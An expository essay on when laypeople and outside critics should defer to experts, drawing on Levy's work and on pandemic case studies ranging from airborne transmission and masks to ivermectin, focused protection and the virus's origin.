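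Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They argue that this is not enough, because long experience in a field also teaches people whose opinions to take seriously and when to be careful about dissenting, and trespassers almost always lack this know-how. A statistician might find a real error in a medical study without knowing that doctors stopped relying on that study years ago. But the same experience can pass on a field's blind spots, because specialists also learn whom to ignore and may ignore a critic who is right.

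### Reasonable trust in the wrong people

People who reject one group of experts often defer to someone else. Levy (2017) argues in *Due deference to denialism* that this can be a reasonable response to misleading signals. From early childhood, people prefer informants who seem competent and benevolent, and they treat shared values as a sign of benevolence. This is sensible because people who share your values are less likely to exploit you.

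Trusting people who seem both knowledgeable and friendly fails when the answer to a factual question becomes a sign of political loyalty. Once Americans came to associate concern about climate change with the left, scientists who said that humans were warming the planet seemed to conservatives to be taking the other side. Conservatives therefore trusted other people, whose views did not come from the main body of climate scientists. Liberals used the same method and ended up deferring to those scientists, which Levy attributes to luck rather than greater rationality.

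Some evidence suggests that the source matters in this way. Levy cites research in which correcting false claims about US health-care reform worked on conservatives when the corrections came from other conservatives. He also agrees that overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly everyone overrates individual reasoning. About 10% of people working alone solve a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with about 70% after discussing it in a group. Even psychologists who study reasoning underestimated how much the discussion would help.

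Levy claims only that people who hold the resulting beliefs need not be at fault, not that the beliefs are well founded. Even this may be too generous. If stating a conclusion is enough to lose a listener's trust, no expert can ever correct that listener. A careful person would look for signs of goodwill that don't depend on the conclusion, for example by asking whether scientists who share their politics agree with it. But someone whose friends and newspapers all rely on the same sources may see no need to check, much as the people who read half the arguments about the fictional school didn't suspect there were others.

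### Doing your own research

Someone who does not know whom to trust may examine the evidence directly. Levy (2022) observes in *Do your own research!* that people who reject official accounts often work hard at this. Some online groups that opposed pandemic mask rules taught members to analyse raw infection figures and banned links to outsiders' interpretations.

Levy thinks such research often leads people astray. Expertise is so specific that a specialist in a neighbouring field may be unable to judge a claim, and laypeople have to choose between plausible articles and plausible rebuttals with even less knowledge. Deferring to experts is therefore the more reliable way to reach the truth when a question needs expertise and the experts agree. He also argues that independent research can be expected to do no better even when the authorities are unreliable. This is less convincing, because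 a layperson who distrusts the authorities can suspend judgement instead of deferring to them or doing independent research. That choice was open to anyone who suspected that Soviet scientific institutions, which Levy mentions, were promoting Trofim Lysenko's false biology for political reasons.

Levy recommends two safer kinds of research. What he calls shallow research means using mainstream sources to decide whom to trust. To assess the Holocaust denier David Irving, a reader can compare his credentials with those of the historian Richard Evans and read Evans's book about him, without searching the German archives. Exploratory research aims at understanding. Levy compares it to a school experiment on Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it. If the result contradicts the law, the student blames the experiment. He suggests that laypeople study vaccines or climate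 change in the same way, expecting to meet objections they can't answer.

The drawback is that people who treat every discrepancy as their own mistake will rarely discover anyone else's. Levy accepts this drawback, but says that enough failures of different kinds can add up to evidence against the experts. At that point, he thinks the layperson should consult others, especially people with more expertise. He cannot say how many failures are enough. He also acknowledges that lay research has sometimes been valuable, as when AIDS activists learned enough virology to influence how scientists studied the disease.

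Levy considers the danger that research will make people feel they understand more than they do, but he sees no reason in principle why the gap between felt and real understanding should grow. The experiments on watching skilled performers suggest that it can grow, at least for physical skills.

Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested the effect of online research more directly in five experiments, published in *Nature* in 2024. In one, they asked people to judge whether recent news articles were true and encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online first. This group was about 19% more likely than the others to rate a false or misleading article as true. That is a relative increase, so the difference in percentage points was smaller. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources.

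Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, so part of the effect may be that people more readily believe a story they find repeated elsewhere. Like Goldman's disciples, the sources repeating it may not be independent. The experiments used recent news stories, for which a search engine may find few good sources, so they do not show that looking up a long-studied question, such as whether a common vaccine is safe, leaves people worse informed.

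## Which outsider objections in the pandemic proved right?

In early 2020, health authorities gave firm advice about a disease that nobody had studied for more than a few weeks, and later evidence went against some of it. Critics turned out to be wholly or partly right on four questions: whether the virus spreads through the air, whether the public should wear masks, how early people should have prepared, and whether second vaccine doses could wait. Other objections failed or remain in dispute, so these four cases can't show how often critics were right.

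### Airborne transmission

A respiratory virus can reach a new person in three main ways. Drops from a cough can land in the eyes, nose or mouth, hands can carry the virus there from a surface, or the person can breathe in aerosols, which are particles small enough to float. The World Health Organization (WHO) held that the new virus spread through drops and hands. On 28 March 2020 it declared that the virus was not airborne and called the opposite claim misinformation (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022, *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*). It made an exception only for certain medical procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. This advice gave people reason to wash their hands and keep their distance, but little reason to open a window.

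In July 2020 Morawska and Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, an open letter supported by 239 scientists. They pointed out that a droplet five thousandths of a millimetre across would drift tens of metres in ordinary indoor air before settling. They also cited a Chinese restaurant where one diner apparently infected people at other tables, although video showed no contact between them. They admitted that their evidence was incomplete, but said that the evidence for transmission by large drops and surfaces was no better. They asked for better ventilation, air filters, germicidal lamps and less crowding, and noted that many of these measures cost little.

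WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing. According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage, the dispute was mostly among experts, and politicians and the general public played only a minor part. Lidia Morawska runs an air-quality laboratory in Brisbane that was a WHO collaborating centre, and Donald Milton works at a school of public health. Their supporters included chemists, building engineers and some virologists and physicians. Most of the critics were therefore experts from outside infection control who knew more than its specialists about how particles move through air. Their success is poor evidence that people with no relevant training judge such questions well.

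The specialists' position dated back to 1910, when Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, argued that most infections pass by contact and that worrying about the air distracted people from preventing infection by contact. By then, doctors had blamed bad air for disease for most of two thousand years, and had been wrong about cholera and malaria. Jimenez and colleagues describe how Chapin's view became an assumption. Doctors accepted that tuberculosis was airborne only after an experiment published in 1962, in which guinea pigs caught it on a hospital ward. They did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s.

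*Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes most of WHO's advisers in 2020 as hospital clinicians who were experts in subjects such as wound care, where droplets matter and handwashing works. Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, add that their committee included several handwashing experts but nobody who specialised in airborne disease.

People mostly caught the virus from someone close by, which fits spread by either droplets or aerosols. Droplets fall within a metre or two, and aerosols are most concentrated near the person breathing them out. The pattern therefore favours neither theory, although it was a central argument for droplets.

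WHO also held the airborne theory to a stricter standard of proof than the droplet theory. Jimenez and colleagues report that a review commissioned by WHO considered only whether researchers had found live virus in the air. Nobody had found live pathogens in the air for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox either, yet everyone accepted that those diseases were airborne. WHO published no comparable review of the evidence for droplets. The group includes several leading critics of WHO, among them Morawska, so their suggestions about its motives, such as saving face and avoiding expense, deserve more caution than their points about evidence.

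### The five-micron error

WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated particles larger than five microns as droplets that soon fall to the ground. This contradicts elementary physics, because a small particle's fall time in still air is roughly proportional to the height divided by the square of the diameter. Randall and colleagues cite figures published in 1934 by William Wells, a pioneer of airborne infection research, in which a ten-micron particle takes ten minutes to fall two metres. A five-micron particle should therefore take about 40 minutes, and a 100-micron particle about six seconds.

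Wells himself had put the boundary at about 100 microns, and Jimenez and colleagues put it at 60 to 100. Because a particle's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, the official boundary was 1,700 to 8,000 times too low in mass.

Randall and colleagues traced the five-micron figure back through the citations in official guidance. It probably comes from research in the 1930s and 1940s on which inhaled particles reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Tuberculosis has to get that far to infect someone. After tuberculosis became the standard example of an airborne disease, writers seem to have confused the size of particle that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. The figure is wrong whatever its origin, but this account of how it arose is a reconstruction, since no document shows anyone making the mistake.

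WHO had considered airborne spread and rejected it, but the specialists had overlooked an error in one of their reasons. People outside medicine could find the error because it concerned how particles fall, which is a question of physics.

The official position changed slowly. WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020 and accepted in April 2021 that aerosols were important. Medical journals were starting to accept this at about the same time, according to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*. The CDC posted an acknowledgement of airborne spread in September 2020, took it down three days later, and accepted the importance of inhaled aerosols in May 2021. On 23 December 2021, WHO changed a web page to say that people can catch the virus by inhaling it. Advisory Board's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022) notes that some scientists and health experts defended the slow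 pace while others criticised it.

WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) dropped the size boundary. It defines airborne transmission as the inhalation of infectious particles at any distance. Morawska and Milton were among the experts WHO consulted. The report did not change WHO's guidance on preventing infection, and it records that the experts still disagreed on several points.

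The critics were right that airborne spread matters and that the five-micron boundary was a mistake. Many of them also hold that COVID-19 spreads mainly through the air, but the 2024 report does not settle this because it does not rank the routes for particular diseases. It is also unclear how many infections an earlier change would have prevented. Keeping one's distance helps protect against aerosols as well as drops, so the old advice did some good even though the reasoning behind it was wrong. But that reasoning also led schools and other institutions to make the bad decision to spend heavily on plastic screens, which block drops but may trap aerosols, when they could have improved the ventilation.

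### Masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. Many people saw a contradiction, since a mask that protects a nurse ought to protect a shopper too. Nurses are trained to fit masks and spend hours close to infected patients, so the two reasons can both be true. But these differences only explain why nurses should get masks first, not why masks would be useless to everyone else.

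The critics included the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and some bloggers, but also specialists in other countries. George Gao, the head of China's disease-control agency, said in March 2020 that the United States and Europe were making a big mistake by not having people wear masks. The CDC changed its advice on 3 April, and WHO began recommending masks for the public in some settings in June.

People still argue about why officials resisted recommending masks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On "armchair epidemiology"*, accused them of lying to save masks for health workers. Scott Alexander had suspected the same, but he reports in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, that the CDC had been giving the same advice for ten years, including during the swine flu outbreak. This is good evidence that the agency did not invent its doubts in 2020. The shortage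 may still have had some influence, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said in June 2020 that concern about supplies had been part of the reason.

Alexander traces the doubts to medicine's insistence on randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. Doctors have good reasons for this. For example, studies that only observed patients had suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, but trials then showed the reverse. But he thinks doctors tend to treat "not proven to work" as "doesn't work". Few good trials had tested masks in the community, so the CDC advised against wearing them. Alexander would have put the chance that masks helped at 80% and recommended them because wearing one has so little downside.

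His argument depends on the downside being small. Gregory Lewis, the advocate of epistemic modesty, who has a background in medicine and public health, warned in an April 2020 interview that people might wear damp, contaminated cloth masks for days without washing them. He cited a hospital trial in which workers with cloth masks had more infections than the comparison group. He acknowledged that the trial's main weakness was that many people in the comparison group wore medical masks, so it could not show whether cloth masks were harmful or medical masks were helpful.

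Later trials supported masks only modestly. In a Danish trial with about 6,000 participants, 1.8% of those advised to wear surgical masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others. The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The trial did not test whether masks protect other people. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested free masks and a campaign to promote them in 600 villages with about 340,000 adults. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The benefit was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. The trial measured the effect of promoting masks, and it probably understates the effect of wearing them because most villagers still did not wear them properly.

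A 2023 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that wearing medical masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to respiratory illness. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then said it was wrong to read this as proof that masks don't work, because the trials were inconclusive and many participants had not worn their masks. A Norwegian trial of 4,647 adults, published in 2024, was more favourable. Of those asked to wear surgical masks in public, 8.9% reported a respiratory infection over two weeks, compared with 12.2% of the rest. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms.

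The critics were right that officials had no good grounds for telling the public that masks were ineffective. The trials do not support the stronger claim, common in 2020, that getting everyone to wear a mask would have stopped the pandemic by itself.

### Early warnings

In February and early March 2020, some programmers, investors and bloggers urged people to stock up on food and avoid crowds, while many officials and journalists told people not to worry. Commentators then mocked the amateurs as armchair epidemiologists. In *Authorities and Amateurs*, a blog post dated 24 March 2020, Jeff Kaufman looked at articles that had drawn this criticism and concluded that two weeks later they were "exactly right".

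Kaufman also lists steps that the American authorities could have taken but didn't: telling people to buy food gradually from early February, ordering ventilators, and having hospitals ration protective equipment before it ran short. When the cruise ship *Grand Princess* docked, officials offered 858 passengers a test but said that anyone who tested positive would have to go into quarantine. Even someone with no knowledge of virology could see that this gave passengers a reason to refuse. Of the 858, 568 declined and went home without even being advised to isolate themselves.

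Kaufman thinks that listening to random experts is a better policy than listening to random amateurs, and objects only to dismissing a clear argument because of who made it. His evidence supports no more than this, because he checked only articles that had become prominent enough to attract criticism and did not count the amateurs who were wrong.

Aaronson draws a bolder lesson. He wishes he had listened to people such as Bill Gates and the economist Robin Hanson, though not to Elon Musk. When a friend asked him about the virus on 4 February, he replied within two minutes that the ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now. By the end of March, both of the friend's parents had COVID-19. But Aaronson drew up his list after he knew who had been right, and his essay gives no way a reader in January could have known to follow Hanson and ignore Musk. A commenter made a similar objection, asking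 how many other unreliable people had turned out to be wrong.

Aaronson replied that everyone should trust the early critics more, and that he was multiplying his usual adjustment by about a thousand because the matter was so important. Scaling the adjustment by importance is a mistake, because how far a correct warning should raise our trust depends on how much more likely a good judge was to give it than a poor one. Finding good judges matters more when the stakes are high, but one correct warning is no stronger as evidence of good judgement.

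Alexander argues that the pandemic's scale was very hard to predict, and that the critics' advantage did not lie in predicting it. On 20 February, superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, as there turned out to be. Investors had not seen the pandemic coming either. Alexander concludes that the real failure was to treat an unlikely disaster as if it were no danger.

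The reasoning can be put as a simple rule. If a disaster has probability *p*, and a precaution would prevent a loss *L* at a cost *C*, the precaution is worth taking on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

When a threat has a 10% probability, a precaution is worth taking if it would prevent a loss more than ten times as large as the one it causes. Buying extra tins of food easily passes this test, since people can eat them later. Closing schools does much more harm, so a 10% probability might not justify it. The rule therefore supports the amateurs' advice that households take inexpensive precautions much more clearly than it supports early lockdowns.

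Alexander's best example is the journalist Kelsey Piper. On 6 February she wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and in a second article she urged people to buy essential food and supplies. Her advice was right even though she was wrong about the outcome. His other example, Tufekci, shows a problem with his argument. In 2014 she sounded a similar alarm about Ebola, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she said only that it might happen and because warnings like hers may have helped contain the outbreak. Both points are fair, but they make it hard to say what would count as a bad warning. Judging people who sound alarms requires counting the harm done by their false alarms as well as the benefits of the true ones.

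The computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the story that amateurs saw what experts had missed. He points out, in a reply to Aaronson on the blog Windows on Theory, that epidemiologists and WHO had been warning of the danger, and that WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. He also distrusts his own judgement here, because he has often seen clever people from other fields accept bad proposals in his field and expects that he would be fooled as easily in theirs.

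In a second post, Barak compared what Hanson and a research institute at Imperial College London had posted on Twitter up to 14 February. Imperial had estimated by 25 January that each infected person would infect 2.6 others. Hanson realised in early February that the virus would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in Hanson's posts that readers could not have learned from experts. On 14 February Hanson proposed deliberately infecting volunteers, which Barak thinks makes no sense. Barak chose the one institute and one critic he compared, and the comparison stops just before the weeks when official advice fell furthest behind.

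Aaronson largely agreed with Barak about the experts. In the comments on his own post, he wrote that many epidemiologists and virologists had been right very early, but almost none of them held power at WHO or the CDC. Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned Americans on 25 February that disruption to everyday life might be severe, but a month later the agency was still not advising everyone to avoid contact with others. Early action in the United States was largely blocked. The critics were right about the agencies, but many specialists agreed with them.

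Britain is a harder case, because the government's scientific advisers had weighed suppressing the virus against only slowing it. In the April interview Lewis said that the advisers' papers were weeks ahead of the discussion among effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence to do the most good. He credited the movement with noticing the danger earlier than most non-experts. But he compared its members to stopped clocks, which are occasionally right by accident, and complained that they denounced the government's policy without addressing the relevant issues.

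Lewis also complained that amateurs laboriously rediscovered textbook ideas. One such idea is how to estimate a death rate. Suppose doctors have confirmed 1,000 cases and 20 of those patients have died, an apparent death rate of 2%. If ten more of the patients later die, the rate for this group rises to 3%. But if another 4,000 people had mild infections that nobody detected, and none of them died, the rate among everyone infected is 30 in 5,000, or 0.6%. An amateur who corrects for the later deaths but not the undetected infections ends up further from the truth than before.

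Years later Lewis was less sure what the pandemic had shown. He still favoured deferring to experts, but he also recalled public health specialists making serious mistakes. He guessed that amateurs in his circle, some of whom had disinfected their groceries and put copper tape on surfaces, had corrected their ideas about transmission sooner than most of the profession.

### Delaying the second vaccine dose

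The Pfizer vaccine's trial had tested two doses three weeks apart. In late 2020 there was too little vaccine for everyone at risk, and some people proposed giving first doses to as many people as possible and delaying the second. The economist Alex Tabarrok was a prominent advocate in the United States. On 30 December Britain adopted the policy on the advice of its vaccine committee and extended the gap to as much as 12 weeks. A few days later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to change the schedule and called the idea premature.

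The case for delaying second doses was that the same supply would protect more people. Two doses of the Pfizer vaccine prevented about 95% of illness in the trial, so a million doses given in pairs would protect the equivalent of 475,000 people. Between the first and second doses the vaccine prevented about 52% of illness, so a million single doses would protect the equivalent of 520,000. But the 52% includes the first days after the injection, before the vaccine takes effect. The British committee estimated that protection in the third week was about 89%, which would raise the total to 890,000, but that estimate was uncertain because it rested on few cases.

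The FDA objected that nobody knew how long protection from one dose would last, since almost everyone in the trial had received a second dose after about three weeks. It also worried that people might think they were fully protected and take more risks. Britain had somewhat better evidence for its other vaccine, from Oxford and AstraZeneca, because some participants in that trial had waited much longer for their second dose.

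Some specialists also feared that partly protected people would help the virus evolve to escape the vaccine. Commenters argued about this at length under a post by the economist Scott Sumner (Econlib, 2021). The danger depends on the number of infections multiplied by the chance that each one produces such a variant. Delaying second doses should reduce the number of infections, because more people have some protection, but it might raise the chance per infection. One reader who had followed the experts' discussion reported that the experts disagreed about which effect was larger, and that most found it hard to judge.

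In his post, Sumner defends Tabarrok against the charge that he was not an expert. He argues that experts disagreed, with British specialists favouring the delay, and that Tabarrok's own subject, public policy, includes decisions under uncertainty. By this account, Tabarrok was an adjacent expert siding with one group of specialists against another. American officials had considered the delay and rejected it for reasons that were respectable at the time.

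Later data removed one of the main worries about delaying second doses. Helen Parry and colleagues at the University of Birmingham found that people over 80 who waited about 12 weeks for their second Pfizer dose had peak antibody levels 3.5 times as high as those who waited three weeks, though another part of their immune response was weaker. In Canada, Danuta Skowronski and colleagues found that two doses protected somewhat better against infection when given at least seven weeks apart. In February 2022 the CDC itself advised that an eight-week gap might be best for some people, partly because it might reduce the risk of a rare heart inflammation in young men.

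However, delaying second doses became riskier when the Delta variant arrived. A British study found that one Pfizer dose prevented only about 36% of illness from Delta, compared with 88% for two. At those rates, a million doses would protect more people if each person got two. Britain had already shortened the gap to eight weeks for older and vulnerable people in May 2021. There is no good evidence that delaying doses created the variant. Scientists first identified it in India, where few people had been vaccinated.

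Nobody has directly measured how many lives the British policy saved. Sumner thinks the evidence overwhelmingly shows it saved lives, and points to Britain's falling death rate in early 2021. Some of his readers replied that deaths had fallen in much the same way after the first wave, before there was a vaccine. Britain was also in lockdown in early 2021. The antibody studies and the arithmetic for the earlier variants are better reasons to think Tabarrok was right.

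## Which pandemic objections failed or remain unsettled?

Some critics were right about masks or dose spacing, but others promoted drugs that did not work or predicted very few deaths. Two of the largest disputes, whether to protect only the vulnerable and where the virus came from, are still open.

### Hydroxychloroquine

In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19, and most health authorities wanted trials before anyone relied on an old drug. Objectors said that pharmacies already stocked a treatment, hydroxychloroquine. It is used for malaria and lupus, costs little and has been in use for decades, and it and its close relative chloroquine had stopped the new virus in laboratory cells. Elon Musk suggested chloroquine on Twitter on 16 March, and President Trump was soon promoting hydroxychloroquine. Its best-known advocate, the French microbiologist Didier Raoult, was a specialist.

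Raoult's team in Marseille reported that after six days the virus was undetectable in 14 of 20 treated patients (70%), compared with 2 of 16 untreated ones (12.5%). The team had not assigned the treatment at random, and some of the untreated patients were in other hospitals. It also left six of the original 26 treated patients out of the results. One of the six had died and three had gone into intensive care, while none of the untreated patients had died or needed intensive care. The swab results therefore favored the drug even though the treated group had fared worse. All of this was in the paper when it was published. The journal retracted it in December 2024.

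Specialists also knew that most drugs that work in a dish fail in people. Within months, researchers found a likely reason why chloroquine did. The early experiments used monkey kidney cells, which the virus enters by a route that chloroquine blocks, but the virus can enter human lung cells by another route that the drug doesn't block.

RECOVERY, a British trial run from Oxford, randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25.0% of the usual-care group had died. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result made a large benefit unlikely. The FDA authorised emergency use of the drug in March and withdrew the authorisation in June.

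Supporters of hydroxychloroquine replied that patients needed the drug earlier. In an American trial, 821 people received it or a placebo within four days of exposure. Of those given the drug, 11.8% fell ill, compared with 14.3% of those given the placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant. A much later trial, with more than 4,600 participants, tested the drug before any known exposure and found about 15% fewer illnesses, on the edge of statistical significance. Hydroxychloroquine may therefore prevent a few infections, but it is not the cure its supporters described.

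Bad data also misled people in the other direction. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 patients that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, and WHO paused part of its trial. Outside researchers noticed that the study counted more COVID-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had recorded. Surgisphere, which supplied the data, would not let auditors see them, and the journal retracted the paper within two weeks of publication.

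It was reasonable to hope that a cheap old drug would help, because one did. In June 2020 the RECOVERY trial reported that dexamethasone, a common steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and hospitals adopted it almost at once. This is evidence against the theory that the authorities were suppressing hydroxychloroquine because nobody could profit from it, since nobody could make much money from dexamethasone either.

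### Ivermectin

Ivermectin, which kills parasitic worms, had an even better reputation. Its discoverers shared a Nobel Prize in 2015, and health programmes have given it to hundreds of millions of people. In April 2020 Australian researchers reported that it nearly eliminated the virus from infected cells within two days. The FDA and WHO advised against using it for COVID-19 outside trials. Critics of this advice included intensive-care doctors, most prominently Pierre Kory, who told a US Senate committee in December 2020 that people who took it would not get sick.

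Pharmacologists had reason to doubt ivermectin early on, because the concentration needed to halve the virus's growth in cells was more than 35 times the highest blood level an approved dose produces. Supporters could answer that the drug might work in some other way, and by early 2021 they could point to many favourable trials. Some reviews that pooled these trials found that ivermectin cut deaths by more than half.

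Much of this effect came from studies that should not have been included. In an Egyptian study, the drug reportedly reduced deaths by about 90%. Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found copied passages in the study, and he and other volunteers found duplicated patient records and deaths dated before the study began. The website that hosted it withdrew it in July 2021. When Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool, who had led one of the favourable reviews, removed the studies with signs of fraud or serious bias, the benefit disappeared. Outsiders did find an error that specialists had missed, but it was in the evidence for the drug.

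Three large trials then tested ivermectin in people who were not in hospital.

| Trial | People compared | Result with ivermectin | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER (Brazil) | 1,358 | 14.7% went to hospital or spent over six hours in emergency care | 16.3% |
| ACTIV-6 (United States), three days of treatment | 1,591 | Typical recovery in 12 days | 13 days |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose for six days | 1,206 | Typical recovery in 11 days | 11 days |
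| PRINCIPLE (Britain) | 5,413 | Recovery about two days sooner | – |

Chance could explain the differences in the first three rows. The two-day advantage in PRINCIPLE was statistically clear, but participants knew whether they were taking the drug and reported their own recovery. The drug also did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths. In ACTIV-6, where the comparison group took a placebo, the advantage was at most a day. Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* cites an analysis of 33 randomised trials that found no effect on deaths.

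Parasitic worms may explain some of the early positive ivermectin trials that didn't look fraudulent. In many warm countries people carry *Strongyloides*, a worm that the immune system normally keeps in check. Doctors treat severe COVID-19 with steroids, which suppress the immune system and can let the worms multiply until they kill the patient. Ivermectin would prevent such deaths even if it did nothing to the virus. The dermatologist Avi Bitterman and colleagues compared 12 trials and found 75% fewer deaths with ivermectin where the parasite is common. Where it is rare, they found 16% fewer, which was compatible with no effect.

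The suggestion rests on a small number of deaths, and the comparison used regional rates of worm infection because the trials had not tested participants for worms. Small samples and poor methods could account for much of the pattern. If the suggestion is right, though, some honest doctors really did see their patients do better on the drug.

### Epstein's forecast

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The same day, Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, argued in an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank, that officials were overreacting. He expected about 500 American deaths. He later raised the figure to 5,000 and called the first one an error.

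Epstein looked at the countries where new cases were already falling and guessed that deaths worldwide would stay below 50,000, about eight times the total at that point. He applied the same multiple to the 67 deaths in the United States and got a little over 500.

His mistake was to apply the world's multiple to the United States. Nearly half the world's deaths had been in China, which had shut down whole cities and passed its peak, whereas the American epidemic was just starting. American deaths had been doubling about every four days. People who die of COVID-19 have usually caught it about three weeks before, so most of those who would die by early April were already infected. Deaths would double just over five times in three weeks, rising from 67 to about 2,500, even if all new infections had stopped that afternoon. They rose faster than that, and by 6 April more than 10,000 Americans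 had died. The official count eventually passed 1.1 million.

Epstein also had a theory to support his number. He expected people to protect themselves without orders, and many did. He also expected milder strains to displace severe ones, because severe strains kill or isolate their hosts. Evolution can work that way, but people mostly passed this virus on before they became gravely ill, so a deadlier strain would have lost few chances to spread. There was also no reason to expect such a change within weeks.

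The Imperial figure assumed that people would carry on as normal, so it was not a forecast either. A reader could have doubted it for that reason, as Epstein did, without accepting his alternative.

### Focused protection

By the autumn of 2020, most governments were trying to hold down infections across the whole population until a vaccine arrived. The Great Barrington Declaration, published on 4 October, proposed a policy it called focused protection, in which people at low risk would return to normal life and build up immunity by catching the virus while society protected the old and the sick. It was written by Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health in 2025. All three worked on epidemiology or health policy, so this was largely a dispute among experts, although many laypeople joined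 it.

The argument against restricting everyone equally started from two facts that few specialists denied. The oldest people were more than a thousand times as likely to die from COVID-19 as the youngest, and restrictions did harm of their own, such as missed cancer screening and lost schooling. With risk so uneven, equal restrictions looked wasteful.

The main objection was practical. The John Snow Memorandum, a reply by a group of researchers in *The Lancet*, said that the vulnerable could make up as much as 30% of the population in some regions. Many of them live with younger relatives or depend on carers who go home to families. The declaration suggested testing frequently in nursing homes, staffing them with people who had already had the virus, and delivering groceries to retired people. It left other measures to public health professionals.

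How well the shielding works decides whether the plan is humane or disastrous. Suppose, with round numbers, that a country has 50 million vulnerable people and that 5% of those who catch the virus die. If shielding lets the virus reach one in five of them, the deaths come to

50,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 500,000.

If the virus reaches only one in twenty, the figure is 125,000. The declaration did not estimate which infection rate was achievable. The limited evidence is discouraging. In the west of Scotland, where the government had advised the most vulnerable to stay at home, researchers found that these people were about eight times as likely as low-risk people to have a confirmed infection. Part of the difference arose because doctors tested them more, but the advice clearly did not keep the virus from reaching them.

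The declaration's supporters point to Sweden, which kept schools open for children under 16 and never ordered people to stay at home. By the end of 2020, Sweden's death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's. But for the period from 2020 to 2022, most estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) put Sweden among the lowest in Europe and close to its neighbours. The comparison can therefore support either side, depending on the dates chosen.

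The later figures are good evidence against the claim that a country without a strict lockdown was bound to have a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence for focused protection. Swedes voluntarily cut their travel and contacts, many of them live alone, and the government banned large gatherings and tightened its rules in the winter of 2020. Norway's deaths came mostly after vaccination, so its early restrictions had given people time to get vaccinated. Protecting the elderly was the part of Sweden's policy closest to the declaration, and the country's official commission of inquiry concluded in December 2020 that this effort had largely failed.

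Schools are the strongest part of the critics' case. Among Sweden's 1.95 million children aged 1 to 16, 15 went into intensive care with COVID-19 between March and June 2020, and none died. Someone could have favoured reopening schools on this evidence while rejecting the rest of the plan.

The declaration also gave little weight to the possibility that postponing infections might prevent some of them, because a vaccine could arrive first. Several vaccines were in their final trials when it appeared, and Pfizer announced successful results five weeks later. Nobody can test what focused protection would have done in the winter of 2020, so that dispute remains open, but the declaration had not shown that the policy could work.

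### The origin of the virus

Most virologists thought from early 2020 that the virus had passed to people from animals, as the first SARS virus had. Others objected that it might have escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the first known patients fell ill. They included politicians, online amateurs and some biologists, such as Alina Chan of the Broad Institute.

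Specialists had considered the idea privately. Health Policy Watch describes Anthony Fauci's diary entries from 31 January and 1 February 2020, which record scientists' fears that someone had engineered part of the virus. By March, several of those scientists had published *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, which concluded that the virus was not a laboratory construct. In a later entry, quoted in Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026), Fauci was almost certain of a natural origin but kept "an open mind about the possibility of a lab leak".

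The public saw little of that openness. Prominent scientists and news organisations called the laboratory hypothesis a conspiracy theory, and Facebook and YouTube removed posts that promoted it. In a letter to *The Lancet* in February 2020, 27 scientists condemned suggestions that the virus did not have a natural origin. The letter did not mention that Peter Daszak, who organised it, ran a group that had funded work at the Wuhan institute. The dismissal also treated evidence that nobody had built the virus as evidence against any laboratory origin, though it does not rule out that a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting or growing it.

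The evidence for an animal origin centres on the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) summarises two 2022 studies that found that the homes of the earliest known patients clustered around the market rather than the laboratory. The homes of patients with no known link to the market clustered there too. Within the market, positive samples were concentrated in the corner where vendors sold animals such as raccoon dogs, and a 2024 study found those animals' genetic material in the same area. Nobody has found an infected animal, but this counts less against the market because workers removed the animals before anyone tested them.

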